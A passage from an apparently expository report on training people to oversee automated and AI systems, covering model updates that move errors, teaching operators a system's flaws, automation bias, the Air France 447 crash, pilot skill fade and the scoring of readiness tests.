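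Suppose a worker has learned the old rule perfectly and keeps using it after the update. Before the update, the worker accepts 80 correct answers in every 100 and earns $3.20. If the updated Marvin fails only on small blue squares, the worker still earns $3.20 and can earn slightly more by learning the new rule. But if all 15 errors are now on objects the worker trusts, the worker accepts 65 correct answers and 15 wrong ones, and earns only 20 cents.

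Teams in the game did better after an update that added no new errors. An update that moved the errors left them worse off than if there had been no update, because workers had to learn the new rule, though their performance later stabilised. Relearning was fairly easy in the game because an error occurred every few rounds and feedback was immediate, but operators of a system that rarely fails could take years to relearn its errors.

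Bansal and colleagues also tested whether models retrained by ordinary methods make errors on cases the old models got right. They trained models on 200 examples and again on 5,000, to predict reoffending, deaths in hospital and unpaid loans. They then calculated a compatibility score, the share of cases the old model got right that the new model also gets right. The new models were more accurate, but their scores ranged from 40% to 76%. Most updates to a mature product involve a smaller change, so these figures show that the problem can be large, but not how large it usually is.

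Developers can reduce the problem by changing what they train the model to minimise:

total loss = ordinary loss + λ × ordinary loss on the cases the old model got right

The second term adds a penalty for new errors that grows with λ. Bansal and colleagues found that developers could often gain some compatibility while losing little accuracy, but that high compatibility meant losing more. Martinez, Gal and colleagues (2020), in *Personalization in Human-AI Teams*, fitted the penalty to individual users, which improved the trade-off by about 20% on average and far more for some users. Personalization may suit a personal assistant, but it would be awkward for a crew whose members need to share the same understanding of the machine.

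Operators can't be relied on to notice an update. In *What Lies Beneath?*, Mohanty, Lim and Luther (2025) had people match historical photographs using one of two face recognition models, without telling them which one they had or when it changed. People had trouble noticing the change, though it affected their behaviour and performance. In a two-week diary study, ten regular users of a Civil War photograph site could switch between the models themselves, and developed conflicting theories about how the two differed.

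Simply telling operators that a system has been updated helps only a little. *Assessing Policy Updates* (2025) reviews research in which users often kept trusting a system after an update made it worse, and in which merely announcing an update helped repair trust after failures. It also reports that users tend to assume updates are improvements. An announcement that restores trust without identifying where the system now makes errors could therefore make operators less careful just when they need to relearn the system.

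### When an update should trigger retraining

The FAA has five levels of training, A to E, for pilots who switch between versions of an aircraft. Level A requires only reading, Level B allows computer-based training, and higher levels require more. Owners of other systems can use a similar scale, based on how much the operator's job changes rather than how much of the software changes.

| What changed | Before operators use the new version |
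|---|---|
| Nothing an operator would see or do differently | Update the record |
| A flaw disappeared and testers found no new ones | Send a notice, so that operators can drop unnecessary checks |
| Errors moved, or a warning sign changed | Practise on examples of the new errors, then take a short test |
| The system gained power to act, relies on different inputs, or leaves less time to intervene | Practise the changed duties in a simulator or under supervision, then take a full test |
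| The supplier won't say what changed | Rerun the original tests, and restrict use until the results are in |

To find out whether a new version makes different errors, the owner should run both versions on the same cases and compare their mistakes. Suppose version 4 of the port's camera makes 150 errors in 10,000 vehicles, down from 200, but 120 of them are on vehicles that version 3 labelled correctly. Then 80% of version 4's errors are new, and much of what staff learned about the camera's mistakes is out of date, even though the compatibility score is 98.8%. For an accurate system, the share of errors that are new is therefore a better trigger than the compatibility score. The owner should check separately for serious errors, because a single new way of missing tankers matters more than many cars labelled as vans.

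Each new version should be compared with the version operators last trained on. Ten small updates can each look harmless compared with the one before, but together change where most of the errors occur. Operators who return after a long absence may need training even if the latest update changed nothing important.

Finally, the person who decides whether to retrain should not lose money by saying yes. Boeing faced a large penalty if the FAA required simulator training, and it also supplied much of the information the FAA used to decide. A port could avoid a smaller version of this conflict by having its safety manager run the comparison and make the decision, rather than the camera's supplier or the manager who pays for staff time.

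## Teaching operators a system's boundaries and flaws

Staff at the ferry port need training as well as a written record to spot the tankers their camera mislabels. Their instructors can choose among several teaching methods, but must first decide how much operators need to know about how a system works.

### Does an operator need to know how the machine works?

Hawley thinks that an operator who understands how the control algorithms turn inputs into actions can work out what the system will probably do in a case that no list of known flaws covers. He says that crews who learn only rote drills become brittle in the same way as the software. The F-18 shootdown supports his view, since the fatal order was dangerous only because of how automatic mode works.

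Wood argues that operators mainly need to predict when the system will fail, and that familiarity teaches this better than explanation does. A dog's own handler is likely to predict its behaviour better than an animal psychologist who can explain why dogs behave as they do. Wood can distinguish six ways that Buddy, a pet Labrador, sniffs the ground. One means Buddy has found food and must go on the lead at once, because some human food is poisonous to dogs. Wood could tell a stranger to look for faster, more frantic sniffing, but the stranger would not know how fast Buddy normally sniffs. Experienced pilots and tank crews similarly notice signs of trouble that they cannot put into words. If a system learned its behaviour from data, an instructor may also be unable to explain the mechanism behind it.

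The two positions overlap. Hawley also wants crews to learn from experience when they can trust the system, and Wood accepts that some technical knowledge improves prediction. Wood concedes that familiarity can produce trust without accurate prediction, since pet owners often trust their animals but do not always predict their behavior well. This is a serious problem for the argument for familiarity, because an operator who trusts a familiar system but predicts it badly will rely on it too much.

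An experiment could test the two views by randomly assigning trainees to two courses of equal length. One course would explain the system's inputs and decision rules, and in the other, trainees would watch the system succeed and fail. Both groups would then predict whether the system will be right in familiar conditions, in conditions that neither course covered, and after a software update. If Hawley is right, the trainees who learned how the system works should do clearly better in the new conditions. If Wood is right, those who watched it should do better in familiar conditions, especially when they have only seconds to answer, and not much worse elsewhere.

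The experiments described below do not make this comparison, so the dispute remains open. For now, an instructor can reasonably teach the mechanism where engineers can explain it, as with Patriot's modes, and rely more on experience where engineers cannot, as with the port's camera.

### Briefing operators on the limits

In a briefing, the instructor goes through the record with the operators. This is the cheapest method, but it can change what they think of a machine without having much effect on how well they use it.

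*Evaluating factors that affect trust calibration* (Shaw, 2022) describes an experiment in which 161 students supervised four simulated drones. The drones labelled vehicles in photographs as friendly or enemy, and the students could accept a label immediately or first look at the photograph for up to 2.5 seconds. All four drones were always right for some students, while for others one drone was right only 70% of the time. The researchers told some students how accurate each drone was and gave them feedback after every answer.

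Students without this information trusted all four drones about equally, even when one made all the mistakes. Informed students trusted the unreliable drone less than the others, but their decisions were only slightly more accurate. The informed students got both a briefing and feedback, so the experiment cannot show what a briefing alone would achieve.

### Explaining the mechanism

To teach how a system works, an instructor can follow one case from input to output, then make one input wrong and ask trainees what the system will do. For example, an instructor could tell 737 MAX pilots that MCAS reads one angle-of-attack sensor, then ask what happens if that sensor reads 20 degrees too high. A pilot who works out that MCAS will push the nose down again after each correction understands the danger better than one who has memorised a list of alarms.

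For systems that learn from data, engineers have developed "explainable AI", software that shows which parts of the input influenced an answer. Wood doubts that it helps operators much. In an example from the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin, an image classifier produced two heatmaps for the same picture, one showing the evidence for a husky and the other the evidence for a flute. The two looked almost the same. Short explanations leave out factors that matter, while full ones take too long to read in combat. Explanations may also lead commanders to believe that anyone can run an explainable system, or that an operator trained on one can switch to another. Wood concludes that explanations mostly help designers and troubleshooters.

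These objections matter less in a classroom, where trainees have time to compare an explanation with the right answer and can learn which explanations are misleading. Trainees may still need help drawing useful lessons from what they see.

### Worked examples of right and wrong answers

Mozannar, Satyanarayan and Sontag (2021), in *Teaching Humans When To Defer to a Classifier via Exemplars*, developed a way to teach people when to hand a question to an AI. Each example has four steps:

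1. The trainee answers a question or hands it to the AI.
2. The trainee sees the correct answer, the AI's answer, and which choice would have been better.
3. The trainee sees two related cases that mark where the lesson stops applying, along with words that are typical of the cases it covers.
4. The trainee writes down a rule, for instance that the AI is bad at questions about politics.

The method also chooses the examples. It assumes that people who meet a new case recall the taught examples similar enough to it and follow what most of them suggest, giving more weight to the closest. If no example is similar enough, the method assumes people fall back on their earlier habits. A program builds the set one example at a time, adding whichever one would most reduce the errors of the person and the AI together.

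Mozannar and colleagues proved that the examples the program picks achieve at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the improvement possible with the best set of the same size. For example, if the best nine examples would cut errors from 40 to 20 per 100 questions, the program's nine would cut them to 27 or 28 at worst. The guarantee holds only if people learn as the model assumes and never apply a lesson too broadly.

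They tested the method on 150 online workers, in three groups of 50, who answered questions about passages from Wikipedia. The simulated AI was always right on some topics and always wrong on others. One group learned by the four steps. A second saw examples in which LIME, an explanation program, highlighted the words that mattered most, but this group did not get the related cases or typical words. The third group had no teaching but could see the AI's answer before deciding whether to use it. The scores below, out of 100, measure how closely the words of an answer match those of the correct answer.

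| | Four steps | Highlighted words | No teaching, AI's answer visible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall score | 58.2 | 52.9 | 57.6 |
| Questions workers answered themselves | 67.6 | 56.9 | 57.6 |
| Questions workers handed to the AI | 50.7 | 48.1 | 57.8 |
| Workers who wrote down the right lessons | 25 of 50 | 14 of 50 | Not applicable |

The four-step course did not significantly raise the overall score, although the untaught workers had an advantage because they could see the AI's answer. The course helped workers recognise questions they should answer themselves, but not questions they should hand over to the AI. The 25 workers who wrote accurate rules scored 62.8, against 53.5 for the other 25. The rules may not have caused the whole difference, since careful people probably write better rules and answer more questions correctly. Even the workers who wrote accurate rules often did not follow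 them.

The result is more discouraging because this AI's flaws were unusually easy to learn. The researchers first examined a real question-answering model, but its errors fell into only a few small clusters, so they built an artificial one with clearer weaknesses. Half of the workers still missed the pattern. An operator of a real system would usually have to learn a much less clear pattern than "always wrong about politics".

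The experiment also suggests that a course should pair explanations, such as highlighted words, with well-chosen comparisons, which most people seem to need before they can learn a general rule from highlights. Workers who learned by the four steps saw highlights too, so the related cases and typical words probably account for much of their advantage over the workers who saw highlights alone.

An instructor can also tell trainees the rule. *Effective Human-AI Teams via Learned Natural Language Rules and Onboarding* (Mozannar, Lee and colleagues, 2023) describes a later method in which a program finds groups of cases where people rely on an AI too much or too little, and a language model describes each group in plain words. Trainees learn these descriptions before starting work. In studies on object detection and question answering, this could make people and AI more accurate together. Trainees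 also do not have to discover the rule for themselves, which is the step at which half of the workers in the 2021 experiment failed.

### Letting trainees meet failures

The most direct evidence that experience works better than a warning comes from *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control* (Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey, 2008). In the experiment, 23 engineering students supervised a simulated spacecraft life-support system. A computer aid raised an alarm when something broke, diagnosed the fault and recommended a repair. The students first learned to find faults without the aid. Instructors then warned all of them that the aid could fail and told them to check it. In the training that followed, the aid worked perfectly for about half of the students. For the others, it missed two of ten faults, and the experimenter told them afterwards how many they had caught themselves.

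All the students then worked for 100 minutes. The aid handled the first nine faults correctly, failed to raise an alarm for the tenth and thirteenth, and misdiagnosed the fourteenth.

| | Warned only | Warned, and met missed alarms in training |
|---|---|---|
| Readings checked per minute when no alarm was on | 14.4 | 19.1 |
| Did not notice the first missed alarm | 80% | 18% |
| Did not notice the second missed alarm | 22% | 18% |
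| Accepted the wrong diagnosis | About 74% | About 74% |

Most students who received only a warning were unprepared for the first missed alarm. After it, they did nearly as well as the others, having learned from one failure on the job roughly what the others had learned in training. Staging failures in training therefore mainly prepares operators for the first real one. This preparation matters a great deal if that failure could kill someone, but little if it would only waste a few minutes.

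The training also made students more careful only about the kind of failure they had met. Students who had met missed alarms watched more carefully for faults, but accepted the wrong diagnosis about as often as the others did. Bahner and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which students who had seen wrong diagnoses in training checked diagnoses more thoroughly, but did not monitor the system more closely when no alarm was on. Instructors should therefore stage a failure of each important function. Practice with mislabelled tankers may not prepare port staff to notice when low sun makes the camera repeat the previous label.

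Each group had only about a dozen students, so the true effect could be considerably smaller or larger. The test also came right after the training, so it cannot show whether the benefit would last for months.

A larger experiment in 2010 gives some reason to doubt that it lasts. In *Misuse of automation*, Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey tested 88 students in a similar simulation. All of them had passed a test of diagnosing faults by hand, and all were warned to check the aid's advice. The aid gave half of the students a wrong diagnosis at the start of the session, and it gave everyone one at the end, after either five or 20 correct diagnoses.

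| Students who followed the final wrong diagnosis | No earlier failure | One earlier failure |
|---|---|---|
| After five correct diagnoses | 6 of 22 | 0 of 22 |
| After 20 correct diagnoses | 3 of 22 | 2 of 22 |
| Total | 9 of 44 | 2 of 44 |

Overall, one earlier failure cut the share of students who followed the wrong advice from 20% to under 5%. But nearly all of the difference came from students who had seen only five correct diagnoses since that failure. After 20, the two groups were almost equal. The numbers are too small to establish that the benefit fades, and the researchers found no significant effect of the number of correct diagnoses. Still, an employer should not assume that one staged failure will protect an operator for a year.

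Five of the 11 students who followed the wrong advice had opened every reading needed to detect the error. Four of them seem to have looked at the readings without properly taking them in. So instructors cannot judge trainees just by whether they perform the checks. They would learn more by asking trainees to say what each reading implies before accepting the advice.

### Having trainees try to break the system

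An instructor can also give trainees a copy of the system that is not in use and ask them to make it fail. Trainees predict what each attempt will do, run it, and write down any surprise. At the port, they might search old footage for wet, dirty or half-hidden tankers and feed the pictures to the camera's software. They would find some flaws to add to the record, and also conditions in which the camera works though they expected it to fail.

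Wood recommends this because people who have found a system's limits themselves will know better how far they can control it. The "tough cases" that Hawley recommends have a similar aim. Neither writer reports a trial. The life-support experiments suggest that experiencing failures helps, but they do not show that finding them helps trainees more than having an instructor stage them. Trainees may remember a spectacular failure that would almost never happen at work, so the instructor should tell them how common each failure is.

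### Teaching operators about their own bias

Instructors can also explain automation bias and describe accidents it has contributed to, so that trainees might recognise it in themselves, but this is probably not enough. Parasuraman and Manzey's 2010 review, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, concluded that automation bias affects experts as well as beginners and "cannot be prevented by training or instructions". If this means that no training removes the bias completely, the life-support experiments are consistent with that, since some students followed wrong advice even after encountering failures. But those experiments also show that training can reduce the bias. To help trainees take it seriously, an instructor could plant errors in an exercise and show each trainee how many they accepted.

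People also tend to expect machines to behave like people. *Human-Machine Teaming* (Dubrow and Orvis, 2019) gives the example of a self-driving car next to a lorry swaying in the wind. A human driver would move away, so when the car does not, the passenger assumes it has not noticed the lorry and takes over, perhaps steering towards an obstacle that only the car had detected. Dubrow and Orvis recommend training in perspective-taking, which people in multicultural teams use to see a situation from someone else's point of view. With the port's camera, operators would ask what it can see from above the lane.

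The paper is conceptual and includes no experiment. It also suggests choosing operators who are agreeable and inclined to trust, partly because they may accept an AI's decisions without fully understanding them. This could make cooperation smoother, but it is a strange trait to select for when the operator's job is to catch the AI's mistakes.

### Why a little knowledge may increase reliance

Some employers rely on a short general course about AI. A large survey experiment suggests that such a course could make people depend on AI more without making them much better at judging it. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, gave 9,000 adults in nine countries seven or ten seconds to identify aircraft as friendly or enemy. In most rounds, an AI or a human analyst then gave them advice that was randomly right or wrong, and they could change their answer.

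The researchers also scored each person's background in AI from 0 to 1, based on a short quiz, how much the person had heard about AI, and whether they had programmed or used it. People with the lowest scores had an estimated 20% chance of changing their answer after advice from the AI. The chance rose to 25% for people with middle scores and fell to 16% for those with the highest.

Horowitz and Kahn explain this by the "beginner's bubble", in which people with a little experience of a subject become overconfident. People who know nothing about AI are wary of it, while people who know a little feel that they understand it but don't yet recognise its limits. Reichenbach and colleagues describe a process that could increase this overconfidence. Each correct answer from a machine raises the user's trust, so the user checks less. When the machine is reliable, skipping a check rarely has bad consequences,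 so the user skips more. A short course in which every demonstration works may start this process before the operator's first day.

The survey leaves considerable doubt about whether a short course would really have this effect:

- The researchers measured people's knowledge but did not give anyone a course. People who know more about AI may differ in other ways that affect how they use advice.
- Changing an answer is not always over-reliance, because the AI was sometimes right. Among people who had done badly in the practice rounds, about half of the changes were correct at low levels of AI background and nearly 70% at high levels, so knowledge does seem to have improved their judgement.
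- It is unclear how much knowledge counts as "a little". The raw averages peaked near the average score of 0.23, but the coefficients of the fitted curve put the peak at about 0.42, a score that fewer than a quarter of participants reached.
- The participants were members of the public answering a survey. Knowing about AI in general is also different from knowing where one particular system fails.

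A direct test would randomly assign new operators to no course, an hour of successful demonstrations, or an hour that includes failures. Until somebody runs one, instructors can show failures in even the shortest course as a simple precaution. They should also be careful about opening with impressive test results, because participants were slightly more likely to follow an AI described in the survey as extensively tested.

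### Operators as handlers

Wood's 2026 proposal would have future handlers join a system while engineers are still training it, so that the machine is familiar by the time they operate it. Most discussion of military AI assumes that operators meet a system only after its training is finished, which Wood compares to buying a trained dog and expecting it to obey a stranger. Handlers would study the training data, watch which mistakes the system makes and how engineers correct them, and try to trick it. In the field, the handler would decide whether conditions were safe for using the system and would be responsible for the result. After a mission, the handler would help engineers diagnose faults and have a say in any retraining.

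Training handlers while a system is still being developed has a clear advantage, because a half-trained system fails far more often than a finished one. A handler might see more errors in a month than in years of service. But engineers will correct many of those errors before the system enters service. The handler may then remember flaws that no longer exist and have little experience of the ones that remain, so they would also need practice with the finished version.

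Wood describes the proposal as a sketch and has not tested it. A trial could compare handlers who joined during development with operators who spent the same number of hours on the finished system. It would also need to test the "gut feelings" that Wood wants handlers to rely on when time is short. People develop reliable intuitions when they regularly find out whether they were right, but operators of a weapon may rarely learn whether the vehicle it struck was a tank.

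Handlers may also become too attached to their machines. Wood cites a bomb disposal soldier who arrived at a repair shop in tears and asked whether the staff could repair a robot called "Scooby-Doo". Another soldier ran 164 feet under machine-gun fire to recover a robot, although armies buy such robots to keep soldiers out of danger. Wood suggests pairing the handler with the software and loading it into a vehicle only before a mission, so that the handler keeps the same partner if the vehicle is lost. This may stop handlers from running after damaged vehicles, but they could still become reluctant to report the software's faults or accept a replacement.

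The comparison with dogs is weakest for networked systems. A fault in shared software can affect a hundred drones at once, whereas a frightened dog makes only its own mistake. Each handler might notice something odd about one drone and treat it as a local problem. The handlers would need a fast way to compare reports, and someone with the authority to suspend every drone. Shared software also helps with training, because a flaw that one handler discovers is probably in every other copy.

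Many buyers could not follow the proposal in full. A hospital that buys a finished product, for example, usually cannot have its staff join the supplier's training process. It could get part of the benefit by having future operators help run the acceptance tests, so they see the system fail before they have to rely on it.

### When training makes operators too suspicious

A course that stresses flaws can lead people to reject good advice. In the experiment by Reichenbach and colleagues, students who saw the aid give a wrong diagnosis at the start trusted it much less afterwards. Their trust recovered slowly while the aid gave correct advice, but did not reach that of students who had seen no failure. This did little harm in that task, because they checked 97% of the relevant readings instead of 92% and did not take significantly longer. But a missile crew facing a mass attack would not have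 time to check so thoroughly.

Distrust can also spread to reliable machines. In the experiment Shaw describes, uninformed students rated three perfect drones about the same as the faulty one. The students in the life-support experiments, by contrast, treated the aid's alarms and its diagnoses separately. The results probably differ because four identical drones doing the same job look interchangeable, while an alarm and a diagnosis do not. An instructor who demonstrates a failure should therefore say which machines, functions and conditions it applies to, and where the system remains reliable.

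Operators spend much less time checking a system's output if they know which signs suggest an error. Suppose the port's camera labels 2,000 of 10,000 vehicles as lorries, and 12 of these are tankers. Staff who have learned only that the camera confuses tankers with lorries might stop all 2,000, which would take about 67 hours at two minutes each. Staff who have learned to stop flat-sided "lorries" with an orange hazard plate might stop 40, which would take 80 minutes, and still find nine of the 12 tankers.

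Practice with many failures can make a system seem less reliable than it is, as can the errors planted among the insurance clerk's claims. The instructor can use one session full of errors to teach the warning signs, then a second session in which errors are as rare as they are at work.

The same distortion affects how instructors compare trainees. Suppose a test contains 10 wrong labels and 90 correct ones. Anna catches nine of the errors but also rejects 30 correct labels. Ben catches eight and rejects only two correct labels. On this test, Anna does better if a missed error is worse than 28 needless checks. But if both behave the same way at work, where two labels in 100 are wrong, Anna does better only if a missed error is worse than about 150 needless checks. Missing a mislabelled fuel tanker on an enclosed deck may well be that serious, but missing a van that the camera labelled as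 a car is not.

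## Practising takeover, testing readiness and keeping skills

A trainee sorting good labels from bad ones, as Anna and Ben did, knows that some are wrong and has time to look. An operator taking over from a failing machine may have only seconds to notice the problem, identify it and act, after months in which nothing went wrong. The crew of Air France flight 447 were unprepared for this, although they held all the required licences.

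### Air France 447

On 1 June 2009 an Airbus A330 was flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris at night with 228 people on board. The captain had gone to rest, leaving two copilots in the cockpit. At 35,000 feet, ice crystals probably blocked the three air-pressure probes that the aircraft used to measure its speed. The speed readings became inconsistent, and the autopilot and automatic thrust control disconnected. The flight controls also switched to a backup mode without the usual stall protection. A wing stalls when it meets the air at too steep an angle and loses lift, and pilots recover by lowering the nose.

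| Time after the autopilot disconnected | What happened |
|---|---|
| 0 seconds | One copilot takes the controls and raises the nose |
| 11 seconds | The other copilot says that they have lost the speeds |
| 46 seconds | The stall warning starts and sounds for 54 seconds. The pilot applies full thrust but keeps raising the nose |
| About 1 minute | All the speed displays agree again |
| About 1½ minutes | The captain returns. The aircraft is soon falling at about 10,000 feet a minute |
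| 4 minutes 23 seconds | The aircraft hits the Atlantic, killing everyone on board |

The procedure for unreliable airspeed only required the crew to set a suitable nose angle and thrust, and the probes recovered within about a minute. But the aircraft climbed to about 38,000 feet and lost speed until it stalled. Neither copilot mentioned the stall warning. French investigators concluded that the crew had pushed the jet into a stall after mishandling the iced-up sensors, according to Insurance Journal's *Airbus, Air France Found Guilty of Manslaughter Over 2009 Atlantic Crash* (2026).

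Both copilots had practised for unreliable airspeed in a simulator, the one at the controls four months before the crash and the other about six months before. But they had never practised the procedure, or flying by hand, at high altitude. In the simulator, the displayed speeds had disagreed but no alarms had sounded, whereas the real failure set off a stream of alarms and messages. Their stall training was older and consisted of one or two sessions at about 10,000 feet, in which they knew the warning was coming and had prepared their response.

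The design of the aircraft made the problem harder to recognise. No cockpit message showed that the speed readings disagreed. Guidance bars on the main display vanished and reappeared, at times directing the pilot to raise the nose. The stall warning cut out whenever the measured speed fell below 60 knots, because the computer then rejected the readings the warning relied on. At least twice, the warning came back when the pilot correctly lowered the nose and stopped when he raised it again.

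Blame for the crash is still disputed. A lower court acquitted Air France and Airbus in 2023, but in May 2026 the Paris Court of Appeal convicted both of manslaughter and fined each the maximum of €225,000. It held them "solely and entirely responsible", according to Arab News' *French court finds Air France, Airbus guilty of involuntary manslaughter*. Prosecutors had cited poor training and a failure to follow up earlier sensor faults. Both companies said they would appeal, and Airbus (2026) pointed out that investigating judges had dismissed the case in 2019. The verdict shifts responsibility from the pilots to the companies, but it does not show which training would have saved the flight.

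Airlines and regulators changed both equipment and training. Air France replaced the probes and gave its Airbus pilots an extra simulator session that summer on high-altitude flight in the backup mode, the approach to a stall, and landing without speed readings. Airbus recommended similar high-altitude practice to airlines that September. The investigators asked the European regulator to require regular stall exercises, including at high altitude, and to build surprise into training scenarios.

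### Rehearsing failures

Operators who know only rote drills, as Patriot's crews did, can fail when a cue looks different from the one they trained on. Operators can also apply a drill in conditions it wasn't designed for. The investigators thought the copilot flying the Airbus might have been aiming for a nose-up angle of about 12.5 degrees, a figure from the stall procedure for take-off, when the engines have far more power to spare than at 38,000 feet.

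Instructors can make trainees better able to handle unexpected failures by withholding information they would not have in a real one. If instructors announce an afternoon of sensor faults, trainees don't have to detect the faults for themselves. Faults should occur at unpredictable times, and some sessions should have none, or trainees will treat every oddity as the start of the exercise.

Some training cases should be ambiguous. The copilot seems to have feared that the aircraft was flying too fast, while the stall warning meant that its wings were losing lift. Wind noise and shaking fitted both explanations equally well. An instructor can stage evidence that supports two explanations and ask trainees which instrument reading would distinguish them. Trainees can also practise choosing an action that is reasonably safe under either explanation while they check.

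Handovers between people need practice too. When the captain came back, his colleagues told him that they had lost control and had tried everything, which gave him almost no useful information. In a rehearsal, a colleague could walk in halfway through a failure and receive a 15-second briefing on what the machine is doing, what has changed and what the crew has tried. The instructor would then ask the newcomer to explain the situation, so that both the newcomer and the person who gave the briefing could learn from any mistakes.

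Finally, instructors should go beyond scripted exercises. They can move a familiar fault to another altitude, combine two faults, or remove an instrument that the standard procedure depends on. At the drone depot, an operator who has practised landing one drone by hand could face the same task with a second drone failing during the descent, and have to decide which to save first without guidance from the written procedure.

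Simulators limit how realistically operators can practise taking over. A simulator calculates how an aircraft would respond from equations that engineers have fitted to measurements, but few of those measurements come from deep inside a stall, where collecting them is dangerous. Flight 447 met the air at an angle of more than 35 degrees for most of its descent. A simulator that behaves wrongly in such conditions could teach a recovery that fails in a real aircraft. Simulators also cannot easily reproduce the many combinations of alarms that one blocked sensor can cause, and trainees know that no lives are at risk.

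For many systems, simulators are therefore best used to practise the period just after a failure, while conditions are still close to normal. On flight 447 this was the first 46 seconds, before the stall warning began to sound continuously. Once the aircraft had been falling for a while, even an excellent crew might not have recovered it.

### What pilots forget

Pilots lose some skills much faster than others. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) describe a 1971 experiment in which researchers trained pilots to proficiency, kept them from flying for four months and then retested them. The pilots could still scan their instruments and handle the controls well, but they had become significantly worse at recalling procedures, keeping track of their position and recognising abnormal situations.

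Airline pilots fly regularly, but automation does much of the work. Casner and colleagues tested whether this produces the same pattern. They put 16 Boeing 747-400 pilots, who averaged nearly 18,000 flight hours, through about five hours of tests in a NASA simulator. The pilots flew with different amounts of automation and navigated with and without the flight computer. They also faced three instrument failures for which the researchers had secretly disabled the usual alerts. A second pilot carried out routine requests but gave no advice.

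| Test | Result |
|---|---|
| Flying an arrival by hand, without autopilot or guidance bars | Off course in 1 of 48 assignments, off speed in 7, off altitude in 5 |
| The same arrival on autopilot | Off course in 0 of 48, off speed in 4, off altitude in 1 |
| Navigating by radio beacon, without the flight computer | 1 of 16 pilots finished without a significant error |
| Lagging altimeter | All 16 noticed something wrong, 11 checked other instruments, 12 strayed more than 300 feet |
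| False airspeed on every display | 15 of 16 flew until the stall warning went off |

The pilots' hand-flying was a little rusty, but on the arrival the differences between flying by hand and on autopilot were not statistically significant, even though only two of the pilots ever practised with all the automation off. The pilots did much worse on the thinking tasks. Seven were wrong by two nautical miles or more about where they had to abandon the landing, and three descended below the permitted minimum height.

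The airspeed failure resembled the one on flight 447, but these pilots reacted better at first than that crew did. Fourteen of the 16 lowered the nose when the stall warning began, though only five added thrust. Half of them then solved the problem with no more than two warnings, while the other half set off the warning between four and 13 times. Nearly all eventually identified the fault, so the main weakness was how long they took to fly safely after correctly suspecting it.

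Seven of the sixteen pilots said that their employer's refresher courses at least sometimes covered puzzling instrument readings. They handled the three failures no better than the other nine. Casner and colleagues suggest that pilots may rehearse only a few familiar faults in these courses. With such small groups, the study could easily have missed a moderate benefit.

Attention also seems to matter. Every two minutes or so, the researchers asked the pilots what they were thinking about. Pilots whose minds wandered more made more navigation errors (a correlation of 0.56) and set off more stall warnings during the airspeed failure (0.76). Pilots who stop following what the automation does may lose skills they would otherwise have maintained. Alternatively, pilots who find these tasks difficult may be more inclined to daydream.

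Skill fade is the most likely explanation for the pilots' results. Nearly all of them remembered thorough early training in these skills, and the results match the 1971 experiment, which tested people twice. However, the study did not measure the pilots before they moved to automated aircraft, so it can't prove that they once performed better. Its 16 volunteers are also too few to show how common or severe skill fade is among airline pilots.

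Regulators have responded mainly by encouraging pilots to fly by hand. The FAA's *Flightpath Management* (2022) is non-binding guidance for American airlines, which the FAA still lists as active. It recommends that every pilot in the cockpit be fully capable of flying manually, and that airlines identify suitable opportunities to do so on ordinary flights. According to AVweb's *FAA Urges More Stick Time For Airline, Charter Pilots*, a draft warned that pilots might lack the proficiency they need when they must suddenly take control.

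It also covers monitoring and malfunctions that have no set procedure, which matters because the pilots in the NASA simulator were weaker at thinking than at handling the controls. Only asking crews to switch off the autopilot more often would mostly exercise hand-flying, the skill that lasts longest. Casner and colleagues suggest more frequent practice in navigation and fault diagnosis, possibly on ordinary computers, which would cost far less than a full flight simulator. They also suggest training pilots to follow the automation more actively, but doubt whether people can stay attentive to a system that seldom fails.

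### Scoring both kinds of mistake

An operator can look good in a test by intervening at the slightest sign of trouble. Jiang, Sikka and colleagues (2026) found in *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention* that beginners tend to do this, and that their help may achieve little. In the experiment, 27 people (11 novices, 11 with some knowledge of robotics and five with experience) watched a simulated tracked robot explore four tunnels. Each person could intervene once per tunnel by giving the robot a point to head for. The researchers then ran the simulation forward to see how much of the tunnel the robot went on to cover.

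Novices often stepped in as soon as the robot stopped or came close to a wall, while more experienced people waited longer because they knew that the robot sometimes freed itself. When experienced people intervened, they pointed the robot away from the obstacle, but in one tunnel less experienced people sent it back into the narrow passage where it would get stuck. The robot covered more ground with help from the experienced and intermediate groups than alone, but not significantly more with help from novices.

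In the third tunnel, the robot did better alone than with human help. It made its only serious mistake near the end, when it chose a tunnel it had already explored, and few people noticed. Most had presumably used their single intervention on something less important. Novices still rated their confidence in their interventions at 7.0 out of 10 on average, compared with 6.8 for the experienced group and only 4.2 for the intermediate group. Eight people gave no rating, but the result is a good reason not to use confidence as a sign of readiness.

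These findings are tentative. The study had only five experienced participants, and they differed from the novices in more than their training. The statistical analysis also appears to treat each person's four missions as unrelated, which would make the differences look more certain than they are. Jiang and colleagues propose robots that adapt to the operator's skill instead of training everyone to act like an expert, but they tested neither approach.

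A readiness test should therefore include periods when the machine is working properly or is about to recover by itself, and count needless interventions as well as missed failures. Suppose a test has 20 failures and 80 normal cases. The last column below shows the share of failures the operator caught minus the share of normal cases in which the operator intervened.

| Operator | Failures caught | Needless interventions | Difference |
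|---|---|---|---|
| Always intervenes | 20 of 20 | 80 of 80 | 0 points |
| Never intervenes | 0 of 20 | 0 of 80 | 0 points |
| Tosses a coin | 10 of 20 | 40 of 80 | 0 points |
| Can tell the difference | 18 of 20 | 4 of 80 | 85 points |

The difference between the two rates exposes anyone who games one half of the test, but it weighs both rates equally. An employer that knows the consequences of each type of mistake should set a separate pass mark for each rate, such as catching at least 90% of failures and intervening needlessly in no more than 5% of normal cases.

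Examiners should also record how long the operator took, whether they identified the problem, and whether the situation improved afterwards. All 16 pilots in the NASA simulator remarked that something was wrong with the altimeter, so they would all have passed a test that scored only noticing, but 12 of them still strayed from their altitude.

### How many staged failures are enough

Many courses end with a handful of staged failures and certify trainees who catch them all. A perfect score is much weaker evidence of reliability than it seems. An operator who catches a share p of failures in the long run has a pⁿ chance of catching n in a row. The chance of catching ten out of ten is therefore 35% for an operator with a long-run catch rate of 90%, and 11% for one with a rate of 80%.

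If no misses are allowed, a test needs 29 machine failures to show with 95% confidence that an operator catches at least 90% of failures. Anyone below that standard would then pass less than 5% of the time, because 0.9²⁹ is 4.7%, while 0.9²⁸ is 5.2%. Catching ten out of ten shows, with the same confidence, a catch rate of only about 74%, since 0.74¹⁰ is about 5%.

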